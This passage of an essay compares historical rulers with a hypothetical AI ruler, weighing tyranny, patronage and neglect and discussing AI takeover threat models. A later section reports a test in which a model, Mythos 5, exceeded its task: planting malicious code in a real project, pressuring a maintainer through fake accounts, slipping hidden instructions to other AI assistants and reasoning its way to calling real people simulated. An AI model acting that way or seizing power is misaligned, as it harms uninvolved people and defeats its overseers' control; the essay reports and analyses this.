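They also disagree about advice. According to cousin_it, rulers have always preferred flatterers and would choose a flattering AI too. He mentions the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not restrict the government's use of its models. With a flattering adviser, a ruler could lose touch with reality, and other people could seem less and less real to him. Herd answers that a superintelligence would be unlikely to flatter by accident, so the ruler would have to order it to and would remember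 giving the order. Remembering is a weak safeguard, since plenty of kings knew their courtiers flattered them and kept them anyway. Herd concedes that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions.

One reader doubted that comfort improves people, because moral progress often starts with necessity or distress, and a ruler who could have any pleasure on request would have little reason to endure either. The reader thought a three-year-old would probably not grow into a wise adult if an AI granted their every wish and they met difficulties only by asking for them. The reader also thought the ruler's values would depend on the AI's, which could equally lead him towards concern for strangers or towards Scientology.

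Another reader observed that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. A ruler with this worry might control culture and opinion to protect his image. Herd agrees that the desire for status would survive, but he thinks it would mostly help, because the simplest way to win people's good opinion is to improve their lives. This fits the experiments in which powerful people were more generous when others could see them. But Herd admits that a ruler could also use his AI to make everyone admire him without improving their lives.

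Finally, Herd and cousin_it disagree about how many people should control such AI. cousin_it expects that if several rulers competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would win. Herd also fears competition, so he would rather have one ruler than many. He thinks widely available AI that could invent weapons would give an advantage to whoever attacked first. cousin_it expects defences to keep up and would rather let many people own such AI. Both would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence yet, or that any superintelligence follow human values instead of one person's orders.

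If an AI ruled according to its own motives, the argument about means would still apply, because a secure AI would have no plots to fear and little need for anyone's grain. Herd's claim that safety improves character is harder to apply to an AI, because it relies on how human beliefs and moods respond to safety, company and criticism. An AI might respond differently, even if it had learned its motives from people. Herd also starts with a ruler whose goodwill outweighs his ill will, which he thinks is true of nearly everyone, but someone would first have to establish that it was true of the AI. Flatterers might be less dangerous, since the AI would be its own adviser, but it could still have an ideology or prefer other creatures to us.

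### How much rulers had to fear

Past rulers lived in danger. The political scientist Milan Svolik, cited in Kokkonen and Sundell's study of royal succession, counted how dictators left office between 1946 and 2008. Most lost power by unconstitutional means, and members of the ruling elite were behind more than two thirds of those removals, so a typical dictator had more to fear from his colleagues than from the public.

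Kings were in similar danger, but the degree depended on the rules of succession. In Kokkonen and Sundell's data, domestic rivals deposed or killed 57 percent of monarchs where the ruler's brother was next in line, 49 percent where nobles elected the king, and 16 percent where the eldest son inherited. Allowing for parliaments, religion and foreign threats narrowed the gap, but the risk for kings with eldest sons as heirs was still more than 60 percent lower than for elected kings.

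Kings also became safer over time. Kokkonen and Sundell cite a study by Manuel Eisner, who found that murder ended 1.1 reigns per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century and 0.19 in the eighteenth. At those rates, a king's risk of being murdered within 20 years of taking the throne fell from about one in five to one in 26.

Ordinary people benefited from this safety. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how the deaths of monarchs set off civil wars and wars between states. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports that, across 27 monarchies, civil wars broke out less often at successions where the eldest son inherited. But this research measured wars and depositions, so it doesn't show that a king whose heir prevented a civil war cared more about his peasants.

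### Were safer rulers milder?

If rulers repress people mainly out of fear, repression should rise when somebody challenges their rule. Davenport and Loyle report in *The States Must Be Crazy* that in forty years of research, dissent has always increased repression. They find it more puzzling that governments keep using repression, since it only sometimes reduces dissent.

However, governments sometimes identify threats for themselves and act before any dissent takes place, as the United States did in its campaign against communists from the 1930s to the 1960s (Davenport 2015, *Licensing Repression*). A ruler could therefore go on finding enemies after the real ones had gone. Repression also tends to outlast its causes. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, which follows periods of repression from 1976 to 2006, found that governments seldom change course unless something disturbs the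 ruling group, and that democratization did most to reduce repression. A dictator who had used secret police to become safe might keep using them afterward.

Few studies directly compare leaders who are secure in office with those who are not. *State Capacity, Democracy, and the Violation of Personal Integrity Rights* (Young, 2009) does so for 131 countries between 1976 and 1999. Young estimated each leader's risk of losing office from their time in power, the country's economic growth and how often earlier leaders had fallen. Leaders at higher risk were more inclined to torture, kill and imprison opponents in all six of his main models, but the result was statistically significant in only three. Young calls the result "suggestive but not conclusive."

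In one of his estimates, moving from the lowest risk to the highest cut a country's chance of being in the two mildest of five categories by 53 percentage points. But the average risk was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so at most 4 percent of the cases can have scored above one half, and we can learn little from this estimate about ordinary differences between leaders. A slump could also make a leader both less safe and more repressive, without either causing the other.

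Ritter (2014) found that more secure leaders were less likely to begin repressing people, but when they did, the violations were more severe. The paper, *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, used data on all states from 1990 to 2004. Perhaps this is because few people dare to challenge a secure leader, and the leader has little to lose by crushing those who do.

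*Treaties, Tenure, and Torture* examined what happened when countries joined the UN convention against torture. The treaty had no effect under insecure leaders, who used repression to stay in power. It did reduce repression under secure leaders, who had less to fear from protesters and more reason to worry about the courts. Their security helped because the courts could still check them, whereas a ruler with unchecked power would have no court to worry about.

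The timing of purges complicates the picture further. It would seem natural for a dictator to remove powerful officers when he most fears a coup, but they might respond by launching one at once. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, models the choice. Let p₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed now and p₂ the chance that it would succeed later. A purge of strength c reduces the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The officers put up with the purge as long as waiting leaves them with at least as good a chance as striking now, so the dictator can safely go as far as

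c = p₂/p₁ − 1.

Suppose a recent coup has left the officers disorganised, and they have a 20 percent chance of overthrowing the dictator now but would have a 60 percent chance next year. He can purge them until their chance next year is also 20 percent, which means c = 2. If they already had a 60 percent chance and expected to keep it, any purge would provoke them to attempt a coup, so he would leave them alone. Sudduth's data on 438 leaders in 111 autocracies from 1969 to 2003 fit the model, since dictators were more likely to purge officers when the danger of a coup was temporarily low, particularly just after taking power in one.

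These dictators were safe only for the moment, and they expected the danger to return. If the chance of a coup were permanently zero, they would gain nothing from a purge. The finding is therefore compatible with Herd's view of secure power, but it suggests that the period before power becomes secure is dangerous. Someone whose AI had put him briefly ahead of his rivals, and who expected them to catch up, would have a strong reason to get rid of them while he could.

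The evidence that safer rulers are milder is weak, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Long-serving dictators are usually safer than new ones, yet Melnick and colleagues found that torture became more common the longer leaders stayed in power. None of these studies includes a ruler with truly secure power, because there has never been one.

### Harm that served no need

Most research on state violence is about how governments treat dissenters, which can make cruelty look more purposeful than it is. *Examining repressive and oppressive state violence using the Ill-Treatment and Torture data* points out that much of the violence falls on criminal suspects, immigrants and other marginalised people whom the government does not see as a challenge. A ruler's fear of losing power cannot explain this violence, though some of it may serve another purpose, such as getting a confession.

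Louis XIV of France was about as secure as a king could be in 1685. He had governed in his own right for 24 years and had a grown son and a grandson. France's Protestants, the Huguenots, had mostly stayed loyal during the last great revolt against the crown. Yet he outlawed their religion that year, after soldiers he had lodged in their homes bullied many into converting. Perhaps 200,000 fled abroad, often to his enemies, and took their skills with them. Officials sent him glowing reports of conversions, so ignorance explains part of this, but he wanted a country with one faith, and accurate reports would not have changed that.

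Fear is harder to separate from ideology in the great purges of the twentieth century. Under Stalin, secret police tribunals had "anti-Soviet elements" shot or sent to labour camps (Mehrl and Choulis, 2023, *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*). Stalin probably feared conspiracies and a coming war. But in 1937 and 1938 Moscow gave each region a quota of people to execute, so the police were not simply responding to plots they had uncovered.

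The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, using trains and killing workers that Germany could have used in the war. Nazi leaders believed that Jews were a deadly enemy, so a defender of the argument about means could attribute the Holocaust to fear and ignorance. But ignorance is a weak explanation, because anyone could have told Hitler that Jewish children were harmless, and his ideology gave him a reason not to listen. A superintelligent adviser would be no more help than anyone else unless the ruler was willing to hear that his central belief was false.

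Some rulers were cruel for amusement. The Roman historian Cassius Dio, a senator under Commodus, wrote that the emperor once rounded up men who had lost their feet, dressed them as mythical giants and clubbed them to death. Senators hated Commodus, so Dio may have exaggerated. There is less doubt that, for centuries, ordinary Romans went to the arena to watch prisoners die, even though the prisoners were no threat to them. Most of these spectators presumably loved their families and wished their neighbours well, so they would have counted as basically good people by Herd's definition, even though their goodwill didn't extend to everyone.

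Harm of this kind has probably caused less of history's suffering than war, extraction and bad planning. But it is the kind that would remain if fear, scarcity and ignorance disappeared, and a ruler with a superintelligence could do far more of it than Commodus could.

### The arithmetic of small concern

The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year. Suppose a ruler with a superintelligence built one a billion times larger. There may be enough energy for this, since the Sun gives off nearly 20 trillion times as much as humanity uses. If he spent a millionth of the new economy's output on people, each of eight billion people would get about $12.5 million a year. A millionth of today's output would give each of them slightly more than one cent. The economy would have to be a million times larger than today's for a millionth of it to equal what people produce now.

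A ruler who cares a little about people may still spend nothing on them. Suppose he gives their welfare a weight of *a* and his own projects a weight of 1 − *a*. If the value he sees in each grows with the logarithm of the money he spends on it, so that every doubling adds the same amount, he does best by spending a share *a* of his income on people. With a weight of one millionth, they get a millionth of his income. If value instead grows in direct proportion to spending and *a* is below one half, a dollar spent on his own projects is always worth more to him than a dollar spent on people, so he gives them nothing.

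Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone, which assumes that a ruler would enjoy each additional galaxy less. That might not be true of a ruler who collects galaxies, and it would not be true of an AI with what Mohseni calls insatiable goals.

Harming people would cost a ruler as little as helping them. If his ill will towards people slightly outweighed his goodwill, the same millionth of his income could pay for $12.5 million worth of harm to each person every year. If the two balanced exactly, he would spend nothing on helping or harming them. A larger income would let him do more of whatever he wanted to do to people, but it wouldn't make him want to treat them well.

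He need not dislike people in general, either. Herd accepts that most people hold grudges against particular individuals or groups. A ruler who wished 95 percent of humanity well and 5 percent ill would have a kind attitude on average, but he would still want to punish about 400 million people.

A rival project that mattered to a ruler as much as people's welfare might do people no harm if it only needed money. Under the logarithmic rule, a ruler who gave people's welfare and a huge telescope a weight of one millionth each would spend a millionth of his money on each. But if he cared about happy creatures of any kind, and could make new ones that were happier than people for the same money, he would spend the whole millionth on them and nothing on people. This is cousin_it's worry about favourite creatures, and it could happen even if the ruler bore people no ill will.

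Money would not settle the matter if the rival project needed the Earth itself. If the ruler valued the project and the people equally, something minor, such as the trouble of building elsewhere, might decide between them. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a ruler who had the rest would lose very little by leaving the planet to its inhabitants, and even a faint wish to do so could be enough. But if he slightly preferred to have the Earth for himself, nobody could stop him from taking it.

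## Where does the comparison with AI fail, and which way does each difference point?

Every ruler in history had a body, grew old and needed other people to carry out his orders. An AI ruler might differ in all these ways and several others. Some of the differences would remove reasons human rulers had for cruelty, and others would remove reasons for kindness, so we can ask whether each one makes tyranny, patronage or neglect more likely.

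### A ruler without a body or a family

Many kings killed people because they feared assassination. An AI that kept copies of itself in several places would have much less to fear from any one attacker, so it would be less likely to kill for this reason. But having a body gave rulers a stake in their subjects' surroundings. In the summer of 1858, the stench of sewage in the Thames filled the British Parliament beside it, and Parliament quickly passed a law that let London build new sewers. The river couldn't make an AI sick, so an AI would be more likely to neglect it.

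Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) argues that an AI's motives could be less humanlike than an alien's. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury, disease or offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group and resent free riders. An AI need not care about any of these. A humanlike AI would be more like us, but it could have our motives without the circumstances that made them useful. For instance, it might have learned to fear death from human writing, and so persecute people who posed no danger to it.

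Kings also taxed and fought to provide for their children. An AI with no children has one less reason to extract wealth, unless it regards copies of itself as family and favours them over people.

### No death and no heirs

An AI that didn't age could expect to rule for a very long time, and on Olson's theory, a ruler who expects to stay takes better care of people whose work he needs. Rivals would have no succession to fight over. A good AI ruler's policies also wouldn't end with its death, as many of Joseph II's did with his.

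Death has been one of the most dependable limits on tyrants. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Deng could not begin his reforms until Mao was dead.

If a ruler never died, his tyranny, patronage or neglect would last longer but be no more likely. Suppose each ruler has a one in five chance of being a tyrant and reigns for 20 years. Over a thousand years, fifty such rulers would inflict about 200 years of tyranny, mostly in short stretches from which people could recover. A single ruler who reigned for the whole thousand years would have a one in five chance of inflicting a thousand years of tyranny, and would otherwise inflict none. The average is 200 years in both cases, but people living under the single ruler could not outlive him.

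An AI might still change over that time. If it designed a more capable version of itself to take over, it would have its own succession problem, because it would need to make sure the new version had the same goals.

### Copies in place of courtiers

A human ruler's orders pass through people who may change them. Copies of an AI would probably carry out its wishes more faithfully. So if the AI meant well, its help would reach people without officials stealing some of it. It also wouldn't need agents paid on commission, like Leopold's, who ruined villages for a quick profit.

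But officials have also saved lives by disobeying. In 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, leaked the date of a planned round-up, and most of Denmark's Jews escaped to Sweden. A government staffed by copies of one AI would have no official like Duckwitz unless the AI had doubts. Copies would therefore make both patronage and tyranny more thorough.

Copies of an AI might not always work together. In SovSim, the same model played the king and the peasants, and most models still emptied the pool. But each player in that game had its own payoff, while an AI ruler could give all its copies a common goal.

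Copies with no fear of punishment could also tell the ruler the truth. An AI that received honest reports would have known that China's harvests in the Great Leap Forward were far smaller than local officials claimed. Better information makes a well-meaning ruler less likely to starve people by mistake. It does less to protect them from a neglectful ruler, who may know how many people a project will kill and go ahead anyway. It would also help a tyrant find everyone he wanted to punish. Copies of one model would also share its blind spots, and there would be no rival adviser to notice them.

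### Subjects made to order

Kings could exile some of their subjects, bring in new ones, and preach at all of them, but they couldn't make a population that liked being ruled. A superintelligence might be able to, by altering people's brains or genes, or by raising children to its design.

This would give a patron new ways to help, such as ending inherited diseases. It would also let a patron make people content with whatever it provided, which may be easier than providing what they want. Mill worried that good despots made their subjects passive as a side effect. A superintelligence could make people passive deliberately, and their approval afterward would be poor evidence that it hadn't harmed them.

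The power to remake people could lead a ruler with an ideology to kill fewer of them, but it could also make the ideology more dangerous. Harff traces the largest death tolls of the twentieth century to attempts to remake society, and the regimes behind those attempts killed many people who would not or could not fit in. A ruler who could change such people would have less reason to kill them. He would also have less reason to give up, since these projects usually failed partly because people stayed much as they were.

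### Why an AI might rule better than a person

Whether a ruler would use such powers well depends on its motives, and an AI's motives would come from training. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thinks this may be an advantage. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he compares an AI that seizes the world with a person or small group that uses AI to seize it, and leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad. He calls the piece a rough note and says he is less confident than usual in its conclusions.

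Selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and people still gain from both. But developers reward AI models for being helpful, honest and kind. They can also watch a model's behaviour constantly, and its reasoning to some extent, which no parent or police force can do with a person. Davidson concludes that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human. He also expects them to be less prone to sadism and revenge, which motivated some of the worst tyranny, and less likely to make disastrous mistakes, for example when handling threats. But a human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by taking an AI's advice.

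Davidson acknowledges a serious difficulty, which is that developers increasingly train models on tasks a computer can mark automatically, such as writing software. This rewards a model for making steady progress, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with mostly these drives might not be cruel, but it could devote the future to projects that people would find almost worthless. Training for kindness therefore makes an AI more likely to act as a patron, while training for productivity raises the chance of a neglectful sovereign. The mixture may vary by job, since a counselling model would get far more training for kindness than a logistics model. Davidson suggests training programming models inside a simulated company, where they would have colleagues and customers to treat well.

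Some readers who replied to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the website LessWrong doubted that good character explains why AI models behave well. One compared the models to large restaurant chains, which often give better service than small restaurants because they have more reputation to lose. Another agreed that a company has a lot at stake when millions of copies of its model talk to the public. Concern for reputation is a good reason to expect decent conduct from AI products now, but it gives much less reason to expect it from an AI ruler, which would have no customers who could leave.

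### Which minds would seize power?

To compare AI rulers with human ones, Davidson considers only the AI systems and people that would seize the world, rather than the average of each group, because most people never would and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either. He graphs how good or evil the values of each group might be, and marks how bad a mind's values have to be before it seizes power. He gives the AI systems a better average but a wider spread, because we know much less about what their values will be.

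AI systems could be kinder than people on average and still produce less kind rulers if their kindness varies more. Suppose, for illustration, that human kindness follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. AI kindness follows one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and only minds below −1 seize power. That threshold is one standard deviation below average for both groups, so about 16 percent of each would seize power. On a bell curve, those below that threshold average about 1.525 standard deviations below the group's mean. The people who seize power would therefore average about −1.53, and the AI systems that do so would average 1 − 2 × 1.525, or about −2.05.

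A narrower spread for AI systems would change the result:

| Group | Average kindness | Spread | Share that would seize power | Average among those that would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.53 |
| AI systems | 1 | 2 | 16% | −2.05 |
| AI systems | 1 | 1.25 | 5% | −1.53 |
| AI systems | 1 | 1 | 2% | −1.37 |

If the spread in AI systems' values were below about 1.25, the systems that seized power would be fewer and kinder than the people who did. Much of that spread also reflects ignorance, because nobody knows what values training will produce. Better ways of checking a model's values would narrow the spread for AI, but not the variation among people.

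Davidson thinks that whether a mind seizes power depends mostly on how strongly it feels bound to cooperate with others and respect their laws, property and freedom, so the line on his graph isn't quite the right way to picture the choice. An AI with generous goals might take over because it thought it could do more good that way. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept limits, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to make it kind.

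If the least restrained 16 percent of each group seize power, however kind they are, their average kindness is the group's average minus 1.53 × the spread × the correlation between restraint and kindness. A correlation of 1, where the two always go together, gives the same answers as before. With a correlation of 0.5, people who seize power average −0.76 and AI systems that do so average −0.53, so the AI systems are now slightly kinder. They remain kinder as long as the correlation is below about 0.66.

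The correlation could also be higher for people than for AI systems. Davidson expects a person who seized control of the world to be unusually self-obsessed, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). If the correlation were 0.8 for people and 0.5 for AI systems, the human rulers would average −1.22. But he also notes that such people often behave badly to get ahead, and might have less reason to once they had won.

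The example also treats all bad values as points on one scale, whereas a sadist would be a tyrant and an AI that wants something meaningless to us would probably be a neglectful sovereign. AI systems that seized power might torture fewer people but wipe out more, even if they scored lower on that scale on average.

In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, readers disagreed about how far a human tyrant's desire for company would protect people. One argued that almost no capable person wants human extinction, and that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. A human tyrant would therefore keep some people alive, and their descendants might one day live better, whereas extinction would end that chance. Another replied that conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. If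 Hitler could have replaced anybody with an AI he liked better, he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity, and AI companions might prove funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones. If so, a human ruler's desire for company would protect fewer people than it seems to.

### Are current models kinder than people?

Davidson based his high average for AI on the models of early 2025, which he called kind, humble and cooperative. The strongest evidence against extending that judgment to newer models is a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

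Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability that AISI ran in July 2026. AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

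In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. It created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other people's AI assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says staff discovered the incident on 28 July, when they noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems.

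Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. Models on long tasks work from summaries of their earlier work, so the researchers edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm someone. When allowed to continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

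Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found favored the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training to complete tasks caused it, but they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to be sure. Better information may therefore protect an AI ruler's subjects less than we hope, because an AI can explain away facts that stand in the way of its goal, as human rulers often have.

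Other models had the same problem. In 100 other simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and two older models in 7 or 8 percent. Anthropic's later models did so in 1 percent or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their values were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

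GPT-5.5 delivered no attacks in these exercises, but it did attack in replays of the original incident. When it held back, the main reasons in its written reasoning were practical, such as an attack being too difficult. The exercises therefore offer little reassurance about a superintelligence, which would face fewer obstacles.

These results weaken Davidson's claim without refuting it. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only hacking exercises, which began with a record of failed attempts and so gave the models a reason to look for another route. They also had no human comparison group, and people under pressure to succeed cheat too. But Mythos 5 was ruthless when it had a goal to reach, even though it was decent when it answered questions, and a ruler spends most of its time pursuing goals. Models' kindness in conversation is therefore weaker evidence of how they would rule than Davidson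 assumed.

The incident also resembles tyranny on a small scale more than neglect. The model needed someone to accept its code, so it deceived and pressured the maintainer on purpose. Leopold's agents similarly used villagers to get rubber. The model showed no sign of enjoying this. An AI that no longer needed anybody's approval would have no reason to deceive people this way, but it might ignore them completely.

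### The case for expecting no human motives at all

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes expects a superintelligence to be ruthless by default, so Mythos 5's conduct would surprise him less than Davidson's optimism. Evolution gave people social instincts that keep most of us from pursuing our goals ruthlessly, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent.

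Current language models' imitation of people offers some protection, but Byrnes doesn't expect that protection to last. He imagines millions of models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity invented language, science and industry over such a period without outside help. To do as well, the models would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that the only method that would keep working is selecting ideas by their results, and that the influence of human writing would fade as this went on.

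One commenter answered that people also keep the ideas that work, but their social instincts stop most of them from becoming ruthless. A model might learn to imitate the whole process of invention, including those instincts. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks a model that reads the diaries of a thousand students will learn what they knew each week, but not how they learned it. The commenter thought developers could probably build such a model safely in principle, but would probably make it ruthless by accident in practice.

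The disagreement is about whether human motives can survive a lot of training for results. Mythos 5 is some evidence that they can weaken, but its excuses look more human than ruthless. An AI with no concern for the maintainer would have had little need to convince itself that the maintainer was imaginary, unless its training had taught it to produce acceptable-looking reasoning.

If Byrnes is right, theories about rulers' incentives are a better guide to an AI ruler than biographies of dictators. Olson and the selectorate theorists assume a ruler who coolly pursues his own goals. A ruthless AI would fit that description better than Stalin did, because it would not torment people for pleasure or help them because it pitied them.

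### Colonisers, slaveholders, farmers and parents

A superintelligence would be far cleverer than all people, an advantage no king ever had over his subjects. Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a trick or by joining with others, and many rulers died this way. People would have less to offer a superintelligence and less power to threaten it, so it would be more likely to neglect them. This difference is also a reason to look at other relationships in which one side was much more capable than the other or had much more control.

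When European colonisers wanted land more than labour, they mostly pushed the inhabitants aside. In Tasmania, violence and disease reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred within about thirty years of the first British settlement in 1803. In New Zealand, the Māori had muskets and could win battles against British troops. By 1867 they had four seats in the colony's parliament, but they kept losing land. These cases suggest that an AI that wanted the places where people live would treat those people badly unless they could resist. They are weaker evidence about how an AI would behave if it could easily get land and energy elsewhere.

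Slaveholders needed people to work for them, so they are comparable to an AI that still depended on human work. Like employers of migrants in the Gulf, they treated workers partly according to how easily they could replace them. For much of the slave trade, sugar planters in the Caribbean worked people to death and bought others from Africa. The United States banned the import of slaves from 1808, and its enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, mostly through births. Climate and crops explain part of this difference. But American owners still whipped people and sold children away from their parents. Judging by these cases, we should expect tyranny even when a ruler has good reason to keep his subjects alive.

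The gap in ability between humans and animals is much larger than the one between rulers and their subjects. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* suggests that AI is learning from how we treat animals and could someday apply the same logic to us. This worry is more serious for a humanlike AI than for an alien one, because a humanlike AI might inherit the common human belief that the interests of less intelligent beings count for less. But human writing also contains many arguments against cruelty to animals, and an AI could learn those too.

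How animals fare under people depends largely on what people want from them. About 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, most of them on farms, compared with perhaps a billion pet dogs and cats. People keep pets for company and often look after them well, though they also decide whether the animals may breed. They keep chickens for meat and eggs, and breeders have made meat chickens grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s, so fast that many have trouble walking. Wild animals mostly suffer from neglect, as when people clear a forest for reasons unrelated to the animals in it. An AI wouldn't need to eat us, so farm animals are a poor comparison unless the AI found some other use for human bodies. We would be more like pets to an AI that enjoyed our company, and more like wild animals to one that didn't care about us.

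Parents are the most hopeful precedent. They have enormous power over small children, and most use it kindly, at great expense and with little prospect of repayment. But evolution gave parents a strong attachment to their own children, and relatives and courts can step in when that attachment fails. Children also grow up, whereas people would never outgrow a superintelligence. And since we would have made it, a closer family comparison may be grown children with ageing parents, who are sometimes mistreated once they have given up their power.

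We could easily choose whichever of these classes gives the answer we already expected. To avoid that, we should choose by a feature that explains how the weaker side fared and that we have separate reasons to expect in the AI's case. Replaceability is a good candidate, because harsh treatment went with easy replacement both on plantations and in the Gulf, and engineers could investigate whether an AI needed particular people. Intelligence alone is a poor candidate, because people are cleverer than both dogs and chickens but treat the two very differently.

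The right comparison could also change during an AI's rule. An AI that still needed human workers would resemble a slaveholder or a Gulf employer, depending on what it let them refuse. Once machines could do the work, an AI that wanted the land people lived on would be more like the colonisers of Tasmania. If it didn't want the land, people might be more like pets or wild animals, and how well they lived would depend on whether the AI liked having them around.
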